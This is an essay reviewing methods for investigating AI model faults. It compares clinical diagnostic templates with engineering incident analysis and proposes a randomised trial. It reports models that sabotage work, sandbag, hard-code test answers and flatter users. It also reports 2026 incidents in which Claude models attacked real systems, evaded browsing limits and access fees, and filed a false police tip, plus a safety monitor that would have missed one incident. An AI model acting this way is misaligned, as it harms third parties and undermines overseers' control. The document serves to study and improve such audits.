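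Another reason is that investigators can end up using a tool in place of a better method. Those who read summaries of automated test conversations questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. They found some behaviours more often, such as agreeing with users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat). But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat. Honesty steering misled investigators more directly, because steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have. A warm interviewer had a similar effect on chatbots' anxiety scores, and in both cases the investigator has to ask whether the method produced the answer.

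The third reason is that the investigator sometimes failed to understand a good clue. One hidden behaviour was writing the test answers directly into the code when a programming problem was impossible. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to this behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. In another case, the summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

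A structured differential is meant to help here. An investigator who sees the programming features would list possible explanations. The model might have had a lot of programming in its training, might refuse programming problems, or might cheat on them. Each explanation predicts a different response to a problem with no solution, so the investigator would give the model one. Considering other explanations would also guard against false confessions. If an ordinary Llama model confesses to the same fault under the same steering, the confession is not evidence that the model under investigation has that fault.

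A differential would not help an investigator who never opens the tool, although it might show when a tool is needed. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools, not ways of reasoning, so it is unknown whether a differential would have raised any of the success rates. They do report a case in which the investigator made the right connection without one. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two outside methods.

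### False alarms

An investigator who knows that every model has a hidden fault can't raise a false alarm about a healthy one. But in real audits, most of the models a developer examines may have no serious hidden faults.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of them harmless. They trained the other three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent tested all five, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge them. He classified all five correctly, with more than 97 per cent confidence about the saboteurs, and put the chance of sabotage below 50 per cent for the harmless models.

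The automated agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them, because even the harmless versions often misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. One saboteur had written in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". A single statement like that deserves far more weight than it gets in an average. But these models were easy to catch once someone read the right conversations, and the result provides little evidence about saboteurs that hide their intentions.

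False alarms are more of a problem when the fault is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One check is to draw out the model's full ability by other means and see whether its score jumps. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too. An investigator therefore needs to know how much an honest model would gain from the same treatment in order to interpret a jump.

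### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which every training example concerns the planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They compared models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary passages, averaging the difference in activations over each of the first five tokens, or word fragments. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference could be decoded into words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model produce recipes.

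An AI investigator with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the model, and the details more than 30 times as well. Such a result overstates how well inspection works, because a fault that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no such mark, and an investigator would often have no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

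Planted behaviours also show up in what models write. Many public model organisms drift into the behaviour they were trained to conceal when given a few words from an unrelated document. Outside methods can exploit this too, especially if they select text to which the fine-tuned model assigns a much higher probability than another model does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two ways of comparing models on AuditBench. The internal method isolated the strongest change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained with documents, but barely beat the baseline on those trained with transcripts. The outside method exaggerated differences in the models' predictions and performed as well as the internal one.

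Minder and colleagues suggested mixing unrelated text into the training to remove the traces. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this unreliable in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to teach small models harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and matched how often the models showed each habit. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered an activation oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times.

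The training method mattered much more. Szablewski and colleagues also had fresh models learn a habit by imitating the outputs of models that already had it. The oracle identified the habit in 16.3 per cent of tests on these imitators, against 41.1 per cent on the models trained directly, although both showed the habit about equally often. The best training method for hiding one habit was often not the best for another. A success rate from a single set of model organisms therefore depends partly on how they were trained, and AuditBench, which uses four training methods, gives a better indication than most.

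A tool that fails on a simple model organism may not fail on a real model. Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by a planted rule, and argued that methods which struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder, real cases. This assumes that a simple model organism is easier to inspect than a real model, which Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) give reason to doubt in *How to train your model organism*. They found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their ability to hold a normal conversation, and retrained 80 of them by a method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. Narrow training can apparently make one tool look better than it is and another look worse.

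In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace also reported a test with more realistic faults. They trained models to let a patient's sex, age or race bias their answers to medical questions, and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Questioning alone worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). This suggests that questioning will become less effective as models do more of their reasoning where auditors can't read it.

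None of these models tries to outwit the investigator. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) states that no existing model organism reliably evades audits by strategy. Most ways of questioning would probably fail on a model that recognised an audit and behaved well throughout, and AuditBench can't show whether inspection would do better.

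### Faults that nobody planted

Finding a planted behaviour is also a different task from explaining a natural one. The investigator in an auditing game doesn't know what the model does, whereas someone investigating a real incident usually knows what it did and wants to know why.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on that second task. They collected odd responses to real users' prompts and had an agent find the causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The agent traced the mistake to the names of the function's two parameters. When it renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

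Another agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It did this with and without an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was the same for a second model under study and for predictors from three companies.

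This is probably because nothing in the tools' output stands out when a mistake is natural. The cause is usually something in the prompt, which the investigator can already read. In a model with a planted secret, the tools pick up an idea that appears nowhere in the conversation, and the investigator can follow it up. For natural mistakes, the tools' output generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection for 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

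The test was demanding because the agent could read activations but not alter them, since steering would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. It was also unrepresentative, because every behaviour had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt, without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools are most valuable where no such experiment exists, such as when a model may have recognised a test without mentioning it. They still regard their result as a bad sign for those cases, because failing on questions with checkable answers is a reason to trust the tools less when nobody can check.

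Supporters of internal tools often reply that the tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, including the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for the five likeliest explanations. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the task easier. Still, if a model can list the right explanation from a description alone, the harder task is choosing between explanations, which is the purpose of a differential diagnosis.

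In the hypothetical case of the deleted test, an investigator could distinguish a misread instruction from a trained habit by rerunning the task, without access to the model's activations. Deliberate concealment is harder to confirm or rule out with reruns. Investigators therefore have the most reason to inspect the model's internals when they suspect concealment, although that is also when they are least able to verify the results of inspection.

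## Would a clinical protocol improve on the investigations developers already run?

AI developers already investigate odd behaviour, mostly the way engineers investigate a crashed server. A clinical protocol would make them write down rival explanations, and what each predicts, before settling on one. Anthropic's investigations in 2026 suggest this step is worth adding. But similar methods have improved doctors' accuracy only slightly, and a clinical report on one of the best-documented AI failures left the step out.

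Engineers use root-cause analysis. They trace an incident back through its causes until they reach some that people can change, and they also ask why nobody caught the problem earlier. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an aviation scheme that covers causes from a pilot's unsafe act to poor supervision and the airline's own practices, whereas a psychiatric formulation has no heading for how the clinic is managed.

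### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

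OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but compared the fuller account that followed to a good post-mortem of an outage.

The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that several reward signals score the model's replies during training. The update combined changes involving feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

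An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the main signal, then:

total score = *w* × main score + (1 − *w*) × user score

When *w* is 0.8, the honest reply scores 0.72 and the flattering reply scores 0.58. The honest reply stays ahead as long as *w* is above 0.625. If three changes each lower *w* by 0.07, any one or two of them leave the honest reply ahead, but all three reduce *w* to 0.59 and training starts to favour flattery, a problem that engineers would miss if they tested each change separately.

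OpenAI also explained how the update got through its checks. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let behavioural problems block future launches, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement.

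### The same incident as a clinical case

Case 16 in Jeong's atlas, M-CARE's *GPT-4o Production Rollback* (2026), covers the same events. Its diagnosis is "RLHF Over-Optimization Syndrome" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

| | OpenAI's post-mortem | M-CARE case 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several changes that were harmless separately, offered as an early assessment | Training that gave too much weight to immediate satisfaction |
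| Why nobody stopped it | Gaps in testing, and a decision to overrule the testers' unease | No account of the decision |
| Remedies tried | A new system prompt, then the previous version | The previous version |
| Related cases | None | Sycophancy in medical advice, and harm caused by other interventions |
| Proposed tests | Sycophancy tests before release, without details | Rates of flattery, of agreeing with false statements and of giving way under pressure, and consistency across contradictory prompts |
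| Forecast | Some problems will appear only in real use | The fault will return if later updates reward similar feedback |

The clinical report is more useful to someone studying other models, because it links the incident to similar ones and proposes specific measurements. It also sensibly suggests that the flattery came from training and did not develop gradually in use, since it appeared as soon as OpenAI released the update.

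The report's weakest part is the differential diagnosis, which covers whether the withdrawal was an overreaction, whether a prompt could have contained the problem, and whether it will happen again. None of these is a possible cause of the flattery. A real differential might have included the new reward signal, the memory feature and the system prompt, since each would have produced a different pattern. Flattery caused by memory should have been much worse for users who had the feature switched on, and flattery caused by the prompt should have stopped when the same weights ran with an older prompt.

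OpenAI's emergency fix was nearly such a test, because the updated model ran with a new prompt for several hours. OpenAI says it changed the prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but doesn't say how well this worked. The clinical report omits the prompt change and calls the return to the old version the only effective intervention. It concludes that the case confirms Jeong's view that prompts can't control a fault trained into the weights. Jeong may be right, but this case isn't evidence for that view unless someone measures what the new prompt did.

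Other errors come from relying on too few sources. M-CARE lists only OpenAI's April post, although OpenAI had published a fuller account ten months before the report's date. M-CARE says the model had no training signal against agreeing with false statements, but OpenAI says its main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy. M-CARE also attributes the phrase "excessively sycophantic and obsequious" to OpenAI, but it appears in neither of the company's posts.

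The criteria for the new syndrome have a different problem. One is that the fault requires a company to withdraw the model or do something equivalent, so two models with the same fault could receive different diagnoses because one company was more cautious than the other. Another is that an update with badly balanced feedback caused the fault, so an investigator has to know the cause before making the diagnosis.

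Many of these faults come from how Jeong filled in the form, and a more careful investigator could avoid them. But Jeong argues that the format's fixed sequence prevents premature closure, which is accepting an explanation before checking the alternatives. Case 16 shows that a heading for differential diagnosis is not enough to prevent it. The published report also omits the follow-up plan, where M-CARE investigators are supposed to name their next experiment.

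OpenAI's account has no such experiment either. The company could retrain the model three times, leaving out one of the three main changes each time. If the flattery ended only when the thumbs-up signal was left out, that signal would be the best target for a repair. Training a model with each of the eight possible combinations of changes would also show which changes mattered only together, as the country and the misleading client description did in the funding email experiment.

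### An engineering framework with similar headings

Ezell and colleagues drew on engineering and the study of human error to develop their framework for incidents involving AI agents, but two of its three parts closely match two of the Five Ps. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the surrounding software, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions, precipitate the failure. The third part covers errors in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did.

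Their main advantage over the Five Ps is that they link possible causes to the records needed to check them. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its software did not show it all the error messages. An investigator could find this in the agent's activity log but not in the final code. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and give investigators access on request. Public incident databases rarely include an agent's chain of thought, because companies regard it as sensitive.

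They accept that the boundary between system and context can blur, and advise using whichever heading leads to a useful repair. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of how developers built the agent, but it also expresses the task they wanted done. Choosing a heading this way is reasonable for planning repairs, but it would lower agreement between investigators who had to choose only one.

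The framework has no headings for perpetuating or protective factors. In the GPT-4o case, the lack of a release test for sycophancy would have been a perpetuating factor, since the next update could have failed in the same way. The testers' unease could have been a protective factor if OpenAI had acted on it. Engineers would probably find both without a clinical heading, because they routinely ask which safeguards failed.

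### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic has published several investigations of its own models, and in one it publicly withdrew its first explanation. In July 2026 it reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it to them. The models often wrote that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic first concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

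Six weeks later, in its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic rejected that explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models said they believed. Investigators had since rerun the models from points within the original transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Stronger signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

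The same method led to different conclusions about the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself once it realised the target was real, but in reruns it usually carried on. Although the three models had done similar things, a warning about authorisation would have helped more with Claude Opus 4.7 than with the other two.

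Anthropic did all this without a clinical template. It says it rushed the July analysis to tell the public quickly, and a long form would have made that harder. But Anthropic could have added in a few minutes that the models might have been rationalising and that nobody had yet tested this. Trusting the models' stated belief was risky. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

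Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The bias did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding tasks meant to teach better conduct reduced the bias.

#### The October report

Another report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers four groups of less serious incidents. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as instructed.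 Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of them.

Calling the behaviour "persistence", like calling it "test-deletion syndrome", describes it. The label explains the behaviour only if it also predicts something else, such as fewer workarounds when the task offers an acceptable way to stop.

It also fits one of the incidents poorly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic noted that the instructions banned purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

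The missing rule may explain why Claude submitted a form, but not why it made up a sighting. Claude may have treated the page as a practice exercise, or it may have filled in plausible text without considering who would read it. Investigators could test this on a private copy of the page by adding a notice that detectives read every message. If the false tips stopped, Claude had probably failed to consider the reader. If Claude also invented details on a harmless form, such as a request for a gardening catalogue, the problem would go beyond a misunderstanding about police websites.

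Developers have also started to let outsiders examine the same incidents. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate the July cases with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report on tests in which Mythos 5 exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Paired reports like these could show how often investigators agree on a cause, provided each team writes down its conclusion before seeing the other's.

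### Does structure help doctors?

Medical researchers have tested whether structured thinking prevents premature closure and anchoring (holding on to a first impression despite later evidence). In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal and colleagues (2022) combined controlled experiments on tools such as checklists and guided reflection. The tools improved accuracy by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen doctor using such a tool would do better than one without it about 56 per cent of the time.

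The benefit seems to depend on what the structure makes doctors do. In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, some trainee doctors who had recently worked on a disease wrongly diagnosed it in patients with similar symptoms. They became more accurate when they reviewed the case and listed the findings for and against their diagnosis, the expected findings that were absent, and alternative diagnoses. By contrast, Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014 that teaching medical students to recognise and resist such biases did not reduce their errors.

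A general warning to keep an open mind is therefore unlikely to help AI investigators much. They are more likely to benefit from a template that makes them return to the transcript and write down what should be there if their explanation is right. But a template can't supply knowledge they lack. An investigator who has never heard of prompt injection will not list it as a possible cause.

Doctors in these experiments usually diagnose fixed written cases, while AI investigators can run new tests. This could make a structured protocol more valuable, because an extra explanation on the list can lead to an experiment that settles the question, or less valuable, because a careless first guess does little harm if the next experiment quickly refutes it.

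### Do clinical words mislead investigators?

Some critics worry that words borrowed from psychology imply human motives. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI models with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its apparent sentences echoed what its teachers had just signed.

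The comparison applies to several of the M-CARE cases, which rest on an agent's stories about itself. It applies less well to experiments that change one detail and count the results, since these can show when a model is echoing its input. Terrace also corrected the mistake by checking what came just before each sign, a step in functional analysis.

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, argues that AI agents and psychopaths both pursue goals rationally without moral emotions such as guilt or compassion, but for different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel guilt but has an emotional deficit, whereas there is no good evidence that an AI system can feel anything. Nerantzi would still keep the comparison because it is useful for asking whether someone without moral emotions can be responsible for a crime.

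Her distinction is a reason for caution about using such a label to find a cause. Calling a model psychopathic groups it with people whose condition has another origin, so a developer can't learn what to change in training from what psychiatrists know about treating them. Milder words can cause the same problem. M-CARE calls the withdrawal of GPT-4o the first "hospitalization and emergency intervention" for a model. The phrase adds no information about the fault and draws attention to the model, when many of the failures were in OpenAI's testing.

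Defenders of the clinical approach can reply that its useful part is the procedure, which works just as well in ordinary words. "Presenting problem" can become "what happened", and "differential diagnosis" can become "what else could explain it, and how would we know?" Ezell and colleagues show that engineers can separate background causes from triggers without treating an agent as a patient.

This answers most of the objection, but plain words can still attribute human motives to a model. Anthropic's September assessment describes its models as reckless, and "deliberate concealment" in the case of the deleted test also suggests a person with a plan. Such words are acceptable if investigators say what behaviour they predict, though this does not resolve Lindsey's doubt about whether a model has motives coherent enough to name. Engineering terms can mislead too. "Root cause" suggests a single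 cause, but the GPT-4o update may have failed only because several changes combined.

### A trial with known causes

A randomised trial could test both the procedure and the vocabulary. Researchers would prepare perhaps a dozen incidents whose causes they had established. In some, they would have trained the fault into the model. In others, a phrase in the prompt would be the cause, and they would have confirmed this by removing it and rerunning the task. A few incidents should occur only when two causes are present together. A few more should involve a model with no fault that was following a system prompt the user who complained never saw. Without models that have no fault, investigators could learn to find one in every case.

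The researchers would assign investigators at random to one of three groups:

- Free inquiry: investigators work as they like and write a report.
- A plain template: they list rival explanations, what each predicts, and which result would count against their favourite.
- A clinical template: they fill in the same form, with headings such as "presenting problem" and "differential diagnosis".

All three groups would have the same models, tools and time limit. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the procedure helps. Comparing the two templates would show whether clinical wording changes the conclusions, for instance by leading more investigators to diagnose a disorder in a healthy model. The judges should see only each investigator's final explanation, so they can't tell who used which template.

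The main result would be how often investigators named the right cause. The researchers should report agreement between investigators, measured with kappa, as a separate result, because a template could lead everyone to the same wrong answer. They should also record how long each investigation took, since a slow method may be worthwhile for a model suspected of sabotage but not for a minor fault in style, such as too many exclamation marks.

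Investigators would also say how confident they were, which allows the researchers to measure calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the explanation was right and 0 if it was wrong. An investigator who is right half the time scores 0.41 by always claiming 90 per cent confidence and 0.25 by always claiming 50 per cent. Anthropic would have lost less credibility if it had given its July explanation with 50 per cent confidence.

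The trial would have to be fairly large. If free inquiry finds the right cause in 50 per cent of cases and the template in 65 per cent, researchers would need about 170 investigations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each investigator takes six cases, the results are not independent, because some investigators will do well on most of their cases. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, each group would need about 250 investigations, or 42 investigators.

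A benefit as small as the medical average, 0.20 standard deviations, would be much harder to detect. It is roughly a rise from 50 to 58 per cent, and detecting it would take about 600 investigations per group, even before adjusting for repeated cases. AI agents could run that many cheaply, as they did in AuditBench, and developers increasingly rely on them for this work. But a template might help an agent that sticks to its first idea and do little for an experienced researcher, so the trial would need to report results for people and agents separately.
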